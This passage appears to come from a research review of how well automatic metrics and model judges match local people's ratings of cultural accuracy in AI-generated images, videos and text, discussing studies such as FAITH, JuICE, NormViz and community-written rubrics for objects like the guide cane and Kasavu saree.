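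Malakouti and colleagues also compared several metrics with ratings by people from 11 countries, who scored how well an image showed an activity in their own country. CLIPScore's correlation with these ratings was −0.01 for the Global South and 0.04 for the Global North. ImageReward, a 2023 reward model, had an overall correlation of −0.08. Metrics like these tended to give exaggerated pictures higher scores, whereas people gave them lower ones. This is probably because a picture full of stereotypes contains many things that match the country's name, which raises its score on a metric that measures matches.

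The same weakness appears when a model edits a picture repeatedly. In an experiment in *Exposing Blindspots* (2025), image-editing models changed pictures five times in a row to make them represent one of six countries. CLIPScore stayed flat or rose slightly, while scores from raters from those countries fell sharply. The human score averaged image quality and cultural representation, so general damage from repeated editing explains some of the fall. Even so, anyone relying on CLIPScore alone would have missed the decline.

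*Exposing Blindspots* also tested a question-answering metric that can use information beyond the prompt. The metric retrieves background from Wikipedia, a small language model uses it to write yes/no questions, and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL-7B answers them. Given the original picture and three edited versions, the metric picked the same best picture as the raters 73.8% of the time and the same worst picture 83.7% of the time. Random choice would give 25%, which is a weak baseline here. A rule that always chose the original as best and the most heavily edited version as worst might also have done well, because the raters generally preferred the unedited picture.

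CLIP can be misleading for text about images as well. Mukherjee and Ghosh (2025), in *Toward Socially Aware Vision-Language Models*, had five models write children's stories for 42 nationalities, each based on a picture. They measured the similarity between pictures and stories with CLIP, and checked whether this similarity followed the cultural distances between countries in international surveys of values. The smallest model, SmolVLM2, appeared to do best on this test, but its stories got the lowest human scores for cultural authenticity, 3.42 out of 10, compared with 6.28 for Gemma 3 12B.

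This contradiction is weaker evidence than the results for images. Mukherjee and Ghosh used two annotators chosen for their knowledge of several cultures, rather than people from each of the 42 countries. They also averaged the annotators' scores with those of a model, Claude Sonnet 4. SmolVLM2's stories were also the shortest, which may suit a metric designed for captions.

*Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?* (2026) suggests that embedding metrics score regions unequally even when the picture stays the same. It added cultural labels to neutral captions, and the scores fell most for "African" and rose slightly for "American/European". Two other automatic metrics, UMIC and FLEUR, ranked the labels in the same order, but with smaller differences.

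Video metrics that focus on visual quality can also mislead. In the June 2026 tests in *CultureScore* (Rani, Dai and colleagues, 2026), the video model LTX-2 had the highest average on VideoScore, a metric learned from human preferences, but raters from the countries concerned ranked it last. A video that shows a handshake instead of a *namaste* can get the same VideoScore as one with the correct greeting.

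### Penalizing invented and exaggerated details

Malakouti and colleagues designed a metric called FAITH to lower a picture's score for elements that do not belong in it. It first builds a list of what an activity in a given country should look like. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash each propose up to ten descriptions for the background, clothing, objects, actions and spatial layout, and GPT-4o removes duplicates and errors. People from seven countries checked these descriptions and marked 90% as correct.

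A vision-language model such as InternVL3-14B then describes the picture, without judging it. The metric compares the two sets of descriptions by the similarity of their meanings, and combines three numbers:

FAITH = (A + (1 − H) + (1 − E)) / 3

A is the share of expected descriptions that match something in the picture. H, for hallucination, is the share of the picture's descriptions that match none of the expected ones. E measures exaggeration. A language model lists stereotypes of the country, such as red lanterns for China or the Eiffel Tower for France. Another automatic metric, VQAScore, then scores how strongly each stereotype appears in the picture and in real photographs. E is the largest amount by which any stereotype's score in the picture exceeds its average score in the photographs, or zero if none does.

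For example, the pictures that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image made of Global North countries averaged 0.40 for A, 0.46 for H and 0.10 for E. Their FAITH score was (0.40 + 0.54 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.61.

Malakouti and colleagues tested FAITH on 796 human ratings, two for each item. They also asked vision-language models the same questions as the human raters and used the answers as scores.

| Method | Model | Rank correlation with people |
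|---|---|---|
| Direct question | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.10 |
| Direct question | InternVL3-14B | 0.20 |
| VIEScore | GPT-4o | 0.35 |
| FAITH | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.42 |
| FAITH | InternVL3-14B | 0.47 |
| Direct question | GPT-4o | 0.48 |
| Another local rater | – | 0.58 |

FAITH raised InternVL3's correlation from 0.20 to 0.47. This gain of 0.27 more than doubled the correlation, though *Culture in Action* describes it in the abstract as a "27% higher correlation". Most of the gain came from the list of expected elements, since A alone had a correlation of 0.41. Adding the penalty for invented elements raised it to 0.44, and adding the one for exaggeration raised it to 0.47.

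GPT-4o did just as well when asked directly the question that people had answered. Since GPT-4o also helped write and edit FAITH's lists, the metric may work largely by giving GPT-4o's knowledge to a weaker model. That would be useful to someone who wants a small judge that is cheap to run, and a list is easier to inspect than a score alone. But it would not help with customs that GPT-4o gets wrong.

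The design has other weaknesses. The lists cover several valid versions of an activity, such as eating at a table or around a cloth on the floor in Iran, so a correct picture of one version will match only part of the list. An authentic detail counts as invented if the language models left it off the list. Although Malakouti and colleagues criticize CLIPScore, they used it to select the real photographs that define a normal level of stereotyping.

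Their results also show that a judge's correlation with people's ratings can depend heavily on which model made the images. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.53 for images from Flux but only 0.27 for images from Qwen-Image, the newest of the three text-to-image models in the human study. People also agreed less with each other about Qwen-Image's images, at 0.40 compared with 0.65 for Flux's. On Qwen-Image, InternVL3's direct answers had a correlation of −0.14 with people's ratings, and CLIPScore had one of −0.28. A judge that performs acceptably on one model's images may therefore fail on images from a newer model.

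### Have newer judges narrowed the gap?

The gap between judges' and local people's ratings has probably narrowed since GPT-4o, but by less than results on ordinary images suggest. *MACRO* (2026) compared two judges on pictures a model had composed from several reference images. Gemini 3 Flash had a Pearson correlation of 0.82 with human scores, and GPT-4.1 had 0.56. The sample included correct reference pictures with a fixed human score of 10, which probably made high correlations easier to reach. Gemini 3 Flash still matched human scores better than GPT-4.1 without them.

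In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash's ratings of 500 images had a rank correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings. This is not directly comparable with the 0.30 on CulturalFrames, because here the human raters used the same checklist as the judge and resolved their larger disagreements. Their ratings therefore contained much less error than three independent opinions would.

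*NormViz* (Yerukola, Harel-Canada and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest comparison on cultural images. It tests whether models can classify behavior by local norms, using 3,272 pairs of images from 16 countries. The images in each pair differ only in one culturally relevant detail. In one pair, a guest in Japan gives a plate decorated with either three or four koi fish. Four is offensive because the number sounds like the word for death. The model sees each image separately, with the country's name, and labels the behavior as culturally meaningful, offensive or neutral. It gets credit for a pair only if both labels are right, which random guessing would achieve about 11% of the time.

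GPT-4o succeeded on 16.3% of pairs, GPT-5.2 on 22.7% and Gemini 3 Flash on 25.3%. Human disagreement is a less plausible explanation for these errors than for those on CulturalFrames, because Yerukola and colleagues kept only pairs where a majority of local annotators agreed on the labels. Some errors may still come from the labels, since the line between a meaningful custom and a neutral one is not always obvious. GPT-5.2's success rate doubled to 45.3% when a written description replaced the image. It had evidently missed relevant details in many of the pictures, but it still misjudged more than half of the pairs when the description supplied those details.

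In another 2026 test, Johnson and colleagues compared a model judge with human annotators on 300 images of six cultural artifacts. The judge agreed with people on 78% to 88% of the images, depending on the artifact, but for five of the six it called too many images appropriate. Lee and colleagues tested judges on newer pictures, made with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image in April 2026, but their human ratings came from only ten annotators, all aged 24 to 30.

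The most direct check would be to run a current leading model on the CulturalFrames images. Two 2026 papers used the dataset for other purposes. *Debiasing Text-to-Image Evaluation via Implicit Cultural Alignment Reward Modeling* tested a new reward model on pairs of images derived from it, and *When the Judge Acts* studied how judges select images. The largest judge in *When the Judge Acts* had 8 billion parameters, so the paper does not show how a leading proprietary model would do. It also warns that the average human ratings are imperfect references. The correlation between raters is 0.38, so the average of three ratings has a reliability of only about 0.65. A new test would therefore need more ratings per image to distinguish a good judge from an excellent one.

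## Which cultural errors do judges notice, and which do they miss?

When a judge's image ratings correlate poorly with local people's, the correlation does not show what the judge missed. This is easier to see with text, because a judge and a local reader can each mark the words they object to. *JuICE*, a May 2026 benchmark of errors in chatbot answers, compares these markings in four countries. Judges found wrong words and wrong facts much more often than they noticed important omissions.

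### 7,470 errors in 1,050 answers

To build the benchmark, the researchers chose tasks that people often give chatbots, such as writing a story or offering practical advice. Most prompts covered everyday subjects like food, holidays and family life in the United States, South Korea, Indonesia or Bangladesh. Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 mini and Qwen3-235B answered in English and, outside the United States, also in the country's main language. This produced 150 answers for each of the seven country-language pairs. Another model then corrected the grammar so that annotators would not spend most of their attention on simple slips.

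The 44 annotators had each spent at least half their lives in the country whose answers they read. There were ten for each country except Bangladesh, which had 14. They were not representative of these countries, since eight of the ten Koreans were under 25 and 13 of the 14 Bangladeshis were men. Two annotators and two models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, marked errors in each answer, and an error counted only if every annotator who checked it agreed. That left 7,470 errors, or about seven per answer.

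In one thick error, an Indonesian story uses the scent of jasmine to stand for peace instead of spirits and death. In another, a Bangladeshi story has a coffee shop where there should be a tea stall. To catch either error, a judge has to compare the scene with what people in that place would associate with it.

### Judges find few omissions

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest overall F1, 0.51, but results varied widely by type of error. The table shows the range of recall among the six judges with the highest F1, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

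| Type of error | Kind | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit linguistic error | Thin | 0.36–0.72 |
| Cultural inaccuracy | Thin | 0.38–0.69 |
| Cultural connotation error | Thick | 0.25–0.55 |
| Cultural specificity error | Thick | 0.28–0.47 |
| Cultural missingness | Thick | 0.19–0.31 |

Even the best of the six judges found fewer than a third of the omissions. In a typical one, a character in a Seoul sports bar is gripping a soda during a big football match. Koreans usually drink beer with fried chicken on such occasions. Nothing in the sentence is false, so a judge can catch the error only by noticing that the beer is missing.

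The ranges overlap because some judges are better than others at finding errors of every type. On average across the study's 14 judges, recall was only 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones in all seven combinations of country and language. The difference was smaller for weaker judges, which missed many errors of every type, so the stronger judges' lead was largest on the errors that are easiest to check.

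Some of the low recall for omissions may come from the scoring. A judge gets credit for an error only if the number of words shared by its marked passage and the reference passage, divided by the number of words in either, is above 0.2. If the reference is a five-word phrase and the judge marks the whole 30-word sentence around it, the overlap is 5/30, or 0.17, and the judge gets no credit. An omission has no exact location, so two readers who notice the same one may mark different words. The rule can also be too generous, because a judge can get credit for marking the right passage for the wrong reason.

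A second test avoided the problem of boundaries by asking judges whether a given sentence contained an error. Recall was again lowest for omissions, at 0.10 to 0.31, although it may still be unclear which sentence should have mentioned the missing detail. Gemini 3.1 Pro again had the best F1, 0.57. Claude Opus 4.7 judged 85% of the sentences correctly, but its precision and recall imply that only about 18% of the sentences contained an error, so a judge that never reported one would have been right about 82% of the time. When Claude reported an error, it was correct 77% of the time, but it found only 24% of the faulty sentences.

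### Why judges did worst on American answers

Gemini 3.1 Pro's F1 was 0.62 on Bengali answers about Bangladesh and 0.30 on the American answers. This gap doesn't show that it knows more about Bangladesh, because the errors in the American answers were harder for the judges to catch. Of the errors that people found, 70% were thick in the American answers, compared with 36% in the Bengali answers. Most of the Bengali errors were simple language mistakes, which were rare in the American answers.

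Comparing two languages for the same country is somewhat fairer. In South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, judges found a larger share of the thick errors in English answers than in local-language ones. The difference in Indonesia was 7 percentage points. The two sets of answers contained different errors, though, so some of the gap may arise because the errors in English were easier to spot.

### What the reference errors leave out

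Gemini 3 Pro marked an average of 4.9 passages per answer as errors and GPT-5.1 marked 3.3, while native-speaker annotators marked 2.3. The annotators confirmed 84% to 93% of the models' markings, depending on the model and the setting, so the models found many errors that the annotators had overlooked but accepted once they saw them. This is a good reason to use a model judge alongside people.

People and models tended to find different kinds of error. Thick errors made up 47% of the errors that people found, 39% of those that Gemini 3 Pro found and 24% of those that GPT-5.1 found. Including the models' finds therefore shifted the reference toward errors that models are good at finding. On the errors that people had found, Gemini 3 Flash had the highest recall, 0.48. The best F1 on this subset was only 0.26, but this understates performance because genuine errors that only a model had found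 count as false alarms.

Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had a further advantage. Before testing the judges, the researchers used it to tidy the annotations, including where each marked passage began and ended. If it trimmed the passages the way it would mark them itself, its own markings would overlap with them more. The researchers reviewed 200 of the edited annotations and found added details in only two, but they were checking for changes in meaning, not in where passages began and ended.

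Requiring annotators to agree probably removed more thick errors than thin ones. A second speaker confirmed 87% of the errors the first had marked in the Bengali answers, but only 64% in the American answers, where thick errors were most common. Some of the rejected markings may have been errors that only a Catholic or an older reader would notice.

A recall of 0.48 might be no worse than a person's on the same test, because one Korean student might find only half of the errors that another finds. The confirmation rates don't show whether this is so, since it is easier to agree with an error that someone has pointed out than to spot it. *JuICE* is therefore better evidence about which errors judges miss than about how far they fall short of a local reader.

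### High scores for wrong answers about Igbo culture

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, October 2026) found that a judge may overlook a mistake and score the answer too high when it gives scores instead of marking errors. About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. The study's questions cover topics such as proverbs, burial customs and what it means when a kola nut breaks into exactly five parts. Eight language models answered 59 of the questions in two to four sentences, in English and in Igbo.

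A native-speaking linguist scored the answers from 0 to 2 on four criteria. Gemini 2.0 Flash then scored the 1,238 answers from the other seven models on the same criteria. The table reports weighted kappa, a measure of agreement that treats scores of 0 and 2 as a larger disagreement than scores of 0 and 1.

| Criterion | What it covers | Weighted kappa | Same score | Linguist's average | Judge's average |
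|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic quality | Fluency and grammar | 0.83 | 91% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Pragmatic proficiency | Fit with the context | 0.26 | 22% | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Epistemic fidelity | Factual accuracy and cultural reliability | 0.11 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Representational richness | Depth and nuance | 0.10 | 60% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

Gemini's average fidelity score was more than ten times the linguist's, and the two gave the same score 60% of the time. The linguist's average of 0.05 implies that about 95% of the linguist's scores were zero, so a judge that always gave zero would have matched about 95% of them.

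The linguist gave every answer the same score for fidelity as for richness, so the two low kappas for content are one finding. Uzor and colleagues argue that this scoring is reasonable because details built on a false premise do not add depth. But an answer can also be accurate and sparse, and the linguist never scored one that way.

The high kappa for language partly reflects how easy it was to tell some of the answers apart. The smallest models broke down when writing Igbo, and one answer was almost entirely a single repeated word. The judge also ordered the answers well on pragmatic proficiency, with a rank correlation of 0.88, but its scores were far too high. For each of the seven models, the linguist's average score for pragmatic proficiency was about half the average for language, so much of the agreement on order may again reflect fluency.

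One linguist supplied all the human scores, so the judge's leniency cannot be separated from the linguist's strictness. The linguist was also instructed to give the lower score when in doubt. The linguist classified 93% of the English answers as mainly hallucinations, yet GPT-4o mini chose the correct option for 87% of the same questions in multiple-choice form. Uzor and colleagues attribute this contrast to models picking plausible options without understanding them, but a second linguist might also have given partial credit more often. Uzor and colleagues plan to check this by having two people score 100 to 200 answers.

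The judge may have been lenient because it lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. When Gemini 2.0 Flash answered the questions itself, the linguist rated only 26% of its answers fully correct. A judge that would explain the kola nut incorrectly cannot reliably recognize someone else's mistake about it. Gemini 2.0 Flash is several generations old, so a current model might do better.

### Studies that find good agreement

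Other studies report much better results. In *CURE*, a 2025 set of cultural reasoning tests by Truong Vo and Sanmi Koyejo (unrelated to the image study *CuRe*), ten language models answered questions about social situations and explained their answers. GPT-5 then scored the explanations. For one dataset, it checked whether an explanation covered every essential element of a written norm. The other three checks concerned the norms of particular subgroups, the meaning of symbols, and whether the explanation connected the norm to the person and the situation.

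Three trained annotators scored 400 of the responses with the same rubrics. GPT-5's scores correlated with theirs at 0.72 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. GPT-5 agreed with the annotators on whether an answer was correct almost as closely as they agreed with each other (kappa of 0.79 versus 0.82).

Vo and Koyejo also examined the 78 responses with large disagreements. In 38%, the problem was a fine distinction between subgroups, and in another 32%, the judge missed an unstated cultural priority when norms conflicted. In 24%, the response's length distorted its coherence score. Most of these disagreements thus resembled the thick errors in *JuICE*.

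*The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, October 2026) reported similar agreement. The study took norms for 75 countries from the Cultural Atlas, which also supplied the material for the CulturalFrames prompts. Language models then gave advice on situations where the norms apply, such as a host receiving a wrapped present in Indonesia, where people do not open gifts immediately. Two judges, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6-27B, rated the advice as aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with the norm.

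The two judges agreed with people's labels 86% and 87% of the time on whether the advice was aligned (kappas of 0.72 and 0.73). These figures are rough because three annotators supplied only 105 labels for 65 responses. Both judges were stricter than the annotators, unlike Gemini 2.0 Flash in the Igbo study. They called about 49% of the responses aligned, while the annotators called 59% aligned.

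Wan, Chen and Chang (2025), in *InsideOut*, had GPT-4o write interviews between a reporter and a local person in ten countries. They asked judges whether the reporter's language sounded like an outsider's. Two students labeled 100 of the scripts, and kappa between them was 0.60. For the two students and o4-mini together, Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two raters, was 0.53. Because that figure includes the students' agreement with each other, o4-mini's agreement with each student was probably closer to 0.5. o4-mini was the best of seven candidate judges on these scripts, so its score on new scripts might be slightly lower.

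### Does a written norm explain the difference?

The judges in *CURE* and *The Culture Within*, like the people they agreed with, had a written norm or a similar reference to work from. They only had to compare two texts, which requires much less cultural knowledge than finding an unspecified error. One *CURE* dataset covers 145 countries, so its three annotators could not have been local to most of them. High agreement in these studies shows that a judge can apply a norm as other readers would, but not that it would have identified the norm without being given it, or that local people would accept the norm.

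In an experiment by Arif and colleagues, stating a cultural norm in the prompt strongly affected the advice given by three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.5-27B). When the prompt gave only the country's name, 58–75% of their advice matched the documented norm. This rose to 93–96% when the prompt stated the correct norm, and fell to 16–43% when it stated the opposite. For instance, Llama correctly advised that declining a second helping is polite in Sweden, but reversed its advice when the prompt said otherwise. The experiment did not test models as judges, but if a judge treats stated norms the same way, a wrong or outdated norm will produce wrong scores.

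Even a correct norm covers only a small part of what can go wrong in an answer. *JuICE* used Gemini 3.1 Pro to check 210 answers against the norms behind its prompts. The 98 answers that passed still contained an average of 6.1 errors, compared with 8.6 in those that failed. One answer passed because it fit the norm that Korean garlic bread is often sweet. But it also claimed that Korean bakeries put black garlic in chocolate truffles and ice cream, which Korean annotators found alien to their desserts.

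Looking up individual facts did not detect errors well either. The researchers extracted 15,134 cultural claims from the answers and counted any claim without supporting evidence as an error. This reached an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search, both below the 0.25 of Llama 4 Scout, the weakest judge in the main comparison. Wikipedia often had no entry on the subject, while Google Search could confirm claims that an answer had used in the wrong way. For example, one answer correctly called *han* a Korean concept of collective grief and sorrow, but then treated it as mourning for the dead, which is much narrower than what Koreans mean by it.

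Evidence from *InsideOut* suggests that the narrowness of the question is not enough to explain the good results. On the same yes-or-no question, the other six candidates had Fleiss' kappas of only −0.16 to 0.38, and GPT-5 mini was the best of them. Judges in *JuICE* also struggled when they only had to say whether a sentence contained an error. The question in *InsideOut* may be easier because the evidence is in the reporter's wording, whereas the missing beer in the Seoul bar is not in the text.

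A written norm is therefore the most plausible explanation for the high agreement, but these studies also differ in their judges, languages and human raters. A direct test would have the same judge score the same answers with and without the norm, then compare both sets of scores with scores from local people who had not seen the norm.

### When the judge has an expert's answer

Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Cultural Expert-Level Art Critique Evaluation with Vision-Language Models*, gave their judge a full reference answer. Fifteen vision-language models wrote critiques of 294 artworks from the Chinese, Western, Japanese, Korean, Islamic and Indian traditions. Claude Opus 4.5 compared each critique with one by an expert on the same artwork. In the study's February 2026 version, the critiques had to cover five levels of understanding, based on the work of the art historian Erwin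 Panofsky:

1. what the picture shows
2. the artist's technique
3. cultural symbolism
4. historical context
5. the philosophy of beauty behind the work

For a farewell scene by the Ming-dynasty painter Shen Zhou, one model gave generic praise that did not go beyond the first two levels, while the expert identified specific brushwork, historical conventions and aesthetic principles.

Claude scored each critique from 1 to 5 for coverage of the levels, cultural alignment, depth, accuracy and overall quality. The critique's total score was the average of these five scores. Some critiques by the strongest models were elaborate but not especially accurate. Those by Qwen3-VL-235B, for example, averaged 4.41 for depth and 3.33 for accuracy. The Igbo linguist, by contrast, never scored an answer higher for richness than for accuracy.

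The reference did not make different judges interchangeable. Yu and colleagues measured agreement with an intraclass correlation (ICC), which, unlike Pearson's correlation, also falls when one judge is more generous than the other. For two judges and a large number of critiques, it is approximately

ICC = 2 × cov / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

where cov is the covariance of their scores, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and m₁ and m₂ are the averages. For Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on 150 critiques, the ICC was −0.50. Yu and colleagues attribute this to judges using the scale differently. But a difference in generosity only enlarges the denominator, which moves the ICC toward zero. A negative value requires a negative covariance, meaning that critiques that scored higher with one judge tended to score lower with the other.

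The ICC of −0.50 is hard to reconcile with other numbers in the study. In a comparison of eight judges, GPT-5 averaged 4.09 (SD 0.23) and Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 3.42 (SD 0.18). Scores with those averages and spreads could not produce an ICC below about −0.16, so the −0.50 presumably comes from a different set of critiques or a different calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 also agreed poorly, with an ICC of 0.12.

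Yu and colleagues responded by using only Claude Opus 4.5 and adjusting its scores to match experts' ratings. Using one judge removes the disagreement from the results, but it does not show which judge was right. The adjustment could in principle help, since it relies on people. It fits an S-shaped curve that converts the judge's average score S into a calibrated score S*:

S* = 1 + 4 / (1 + e^−(aS + b))

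The calibration curve's parameters, a and b, were fitted to 295 critiques that experts had scored, and the curve was tested on another 155. Calibration reduced the mean absolute error from 0.454 to 0.446 points, an improvement of less than 2%, and made the scores less accurate for Islamic and Indian art. A rising curve can correct a judge that is too harsh or too lenient overall, but it cannot change the order of the critiques, so any ranking errors remain after calibration.

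Disagreement among the experts also limits what calibration can achieve. Their weighted kappa was 0.54 for coverage and quality, but only 0.35 for alignment, depth and accuracy. Like the native speakers in *JuICE*, they seem to have agreed less where the judgment required more interpretation.

### Does the judge favor Western art?

Critiques of Western art scored 0.39 points higher than critiques of Chinese art, and 13 of the 15 models did better on Western art. This might mean that the models write better critiques of Western art, that Claude Opus 4.5 favors such critiques, or both.

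Yu and colleagues checked the gap in two ways. First, they compared only landscapes, and the gap grew relative to the spread of the scores, so differences in subject matter do not fully explain it. Second, in a pilot with GPT-4o and 50 samples, they removed the label naming the culture, and the gap widened from 0.54 to 0.61 points. They conclude that this rules out bias in the judge. But a critique that discusses Chinese brushwork reveals the culture even without a label, so the check shows only that the gap did not depend on the label.

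Yu and colleagues give three reasons for choosing Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge, one of which is that it showed the gap between cultures in a consistent direction. Choosing a judge partly for this reason makes its finding of a gap less informative. They acknowledge that they can't firmly confirm the gap because the judges disagree.

Part of the gap could well be real, since models may have learned less about Chinese painting than about Western art. A judge with the same weakness could widen or narrow the gap. It could fail to see why an observation about a Chinese painting is good and score the critique too low, or miss a mistake and score it too high, as Gemini 2.0 Flash apparently did with Igbo culture. The experts' ratings could help tell these possibilities apart, because they cover 99 critiques of Chinese art and 97 of Western art. If Claude's scores were further below the experts' for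 the Chinese critiques than for the Western ones, at least part of the gap would come from the judge.

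## Does telling the judge what to look for close the gap?

In the studies with the best agreement, judges usually had a written norm to check against. A community might therefore improve a judge by telling it what a good picture of its culture must show. Researchers have tried this with rubrics, annotation guidelines, examples and reference material. These help in some cases, but much of the gap remains. A judge can have the right criterion and still misread the picture, and people can't put everything they look for into words.

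### Rubrics from three communities

The fullest test is the 2026 study by Johnson and colleagues. Between December 2024 and April 2025, they held workshops with ten blind or low-vision people in the United Kingdom, nine people from Tamil Nadu and eight from Kerala. The UK group discussed the guide cane, which a blind person holds diagonally across the body to detect obstacles, and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille. The Tamil Nadu group discussed the mridangam drum and Pallanguzhi, a board game in which two players collect shells or seeds from rows of pits. The Kerala group discussed the Chundan Vallam snake boat and the Kasavu saree, which is off-white with a gold border.

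Participants considered a series of pictures, most of them AI-generated, and said whether each could represent the object in public. The blind participants worked from written descriptions with a partner of their choice. Everyone then listed what a good picture must show. The researchers turned these lists into 48 yes/no criteria, leaving out any that participants strongly disagreed about or considered less essential. A picture counts as culturally appropriate only if it meets every criterion for its object.

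The guide cane has seven criteria. Five concern whether a blind person could use it:

- The cane is not deformed.
- The handle is not curved.
- The cane is a long stick, about five feet in length.
- The body has white sections.
- There is a tip at the bottom.

The other two rule out wooden walking sticks and decorative stripes like those on a candy cane. Participants explained that walking sticks belong mostly to sighted people, so a picture that confuses them with white canes doesn't show what is distinctive about blind people's own objects. One workshop picture showed a white cane with a mushroom-shaped tip, a curved grip and four wide red bands. The cane has the right color and a tip, but the handle is wrong and the stripes probably are too, so the picture fails the rubric.

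When the researchers applied the rubrics themselves, the results matched the participants' majority view on 90% of the British workshop images and 83% of the Indian ones. These figures are probably higher than they would be on new images, because the researchers had written the rubrics from discussions of the same images. The rubrics could also be stricter than the participants. For example, participants accepted eight of the 16 saree pictures, but only five met the rubric. A judge that applied a rubric perfectly would therefore still reject some pictures that the community accepts.

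### How well GPT-4o applied the rubrics

For the main test, five text-to-image models made ten pictures of each object, 300 in total. GPT-4o received each picture with the rubric and answered yes or no to every criterion. Johnson and colleagues averaged its results over five runs and compared them with the answers of the researcher who had led the workshops on the pictured object.

| Object | Appropriate (researcher) | Appropriate (GPT-4o) | Agreement | Agreement if a judge rejected everything | Approximate kappa |
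|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% | 0.67 |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% | 0.27 |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% | 0.14 |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% | 0.57 |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% | 0 |

The last two columns are calculated from the study's rounded percentages and were not published by Johnson and colleagues. They make the agreement of 78% to 88% look much less impressive. A judge that rejected every picture would have matched GPT-4o on the saree and beaten it on four other objects. GPT-4o did clearly better than such a judge only on the guide cane. The boat's kappa of zero is not very informative, because kappa is always zero when one rater gives the same answer throughout, and the researcher rejected all 50 boats. However, GPT-4o approved about one in six of them.

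This would matter to a developer who used GPT-4o as a filter. GPT-4o approved about ten of the 50 notetaker pictures, and the researcher considered only about a quarter of those ten appropriate. For canes, about three-quarters of the approved pictures were appropriate. Approvals were much more reliable when Arif and colleagues had AI judges compare written advice with a written norm, and people agreed with 96% of them. Most of that advice was good to begin with, so an approval was more likely to be right, but the judges also had no picture to interpret.

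GPT-4o may have reached some of its correct verdicts without applying the rubric properly. Of the 44 pictures the researcher accepted, 29 came from the text-to-image model GPT Image-1 and none came from Flux. A judge that simply preferred the style of GPT Image-1 would have agreed with the researcher more often than by chance.

The written rubric was not always enough for people either. A second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, applied the same rubrics. The two researchers agreed on only 64% of the pictures of canes, 20 points lower than GPT-4o's agreement with the first researcher. They agreed on 88% to 100% of the pictures of the other five objects. One cause of the disagreement over canes was the requirement for white "sections", which the second researcher took to mean at least two.

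The saree rubric had a similar problem with its ban on "heavy" embellishment. Workshop participants were happy with a woven pattern in the gold border, but the second researcher had not heard them say so and rejected all embellishment. The two researchers agreed on that criterion only 58% of the time. GPT-4o also had no access to the workshop discussions, which would have clarified what participants meant.

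The study did not include GPT-4o's verdicts without a rubric, so it shows how well one judge applied the community's criteria but not how much the criteria improved its judgment.

### Failures of sight and failures of concept

Many of the judge's mistakes don't show up in the overall verdicts, because a picture that breaks several criteria fails even if the judge notices only one violation. Johnson and colleagues therefore compared the answers on each criterion. GPT-4o agreed with the researcher more than 80% of the time on 44% of the criteria, and less than half the time on 10%.

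| Criterion | Pictures that meet it (researcher) | Agreement | Violations that GPT-4o caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cane has white sections | 100% | 98% | None to catch |
| Saree shows its pleats and drape | 24% | 89% | 90% |
| Cane has no curved handle | 58% | 87% | 72% |
| Cane is not deformed | 82% | 84% | 11% |
| Saree is off-white with a gold border 3–5 inches wide | 86% | 84% | 3% |
| Game board is teakwood | 54% | 56% | 24% |
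| Drumheads are animal skin | 26% | 46% | 31% |
| Drum has no intricate patterns on its body | 34% | 44% | 18% |
| Boat's stern is a straight point, angled slightly upward | 2% | 43% | 42% |
| Braille forms valid cells | 10% | 39% | 35% |
| Leather straps run along the drum | 32% | 39% | 14% |

Johnson and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o does well on conspicuous features such as color, and badly on shape, spatial arrangement and material. Its 98% score on white canes is weak evidence that it does well on conspicuous features, since every cane had white sections and a judge that always answered yes would have scored 100%. On the saree criterion, which combines color with border width, GPT-4o detected almost none of the seven violations. Its results on pleats and curved handles are better evidence that it can recognize some features reliably.

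GPT-4o seems to have misjudged the braille because it couldn't see the dots accurately. The criterion specifies that the dots must form cells of two columns and three or four rows, so applying it requires no further information about braille. GPT-4o still accepted the braille in 66% of the pictures, while the researcher accepted it in 10%. Newer judges may have a milder form of the same weakness. In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, from July 2026, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with people less closely when a picture's correctness depended on individual written characters and fine layout.

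Knowledge about an object may even make a judge describe a picture of it less accurately. GPT-4o reported straps on 88% of the drums, when only 32% had them, possibly because it was describing what such a drum normally has instead of what the picture showed.

The disagreement over patterns more likely comes from how GPT-4o interpreted the criterion than from a failure to detect the patterns, which are fairly easy to see on a drum. GPT-4o and the researcher may have applied different standards for what counts as intricate. GPT-4o's own mridangam rubric allowed some decorative carving. The instructions also told it to use its own understanding of the object as well as the criteria, so it could still have accepted some decoration. This mistake would matter more as text-to-image models improve. The older models mostly left out basic parts of the drum, while GPT Image-1's main fault was adding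 patterns, which GPT-4o seldom flagged.

Other criteria are hard for anyone to judge from a picture. It is rarely possible to tell for certain from a photograph whether a drum is jackwood or a saree is cotton, so low agreement may only mean that the researcher and GPT-4o guessed differently. Removing such criteria would raise the agreement figures, but participants considered many of the criteria with low agreement highly important, so the score would then measure less of what they care about.

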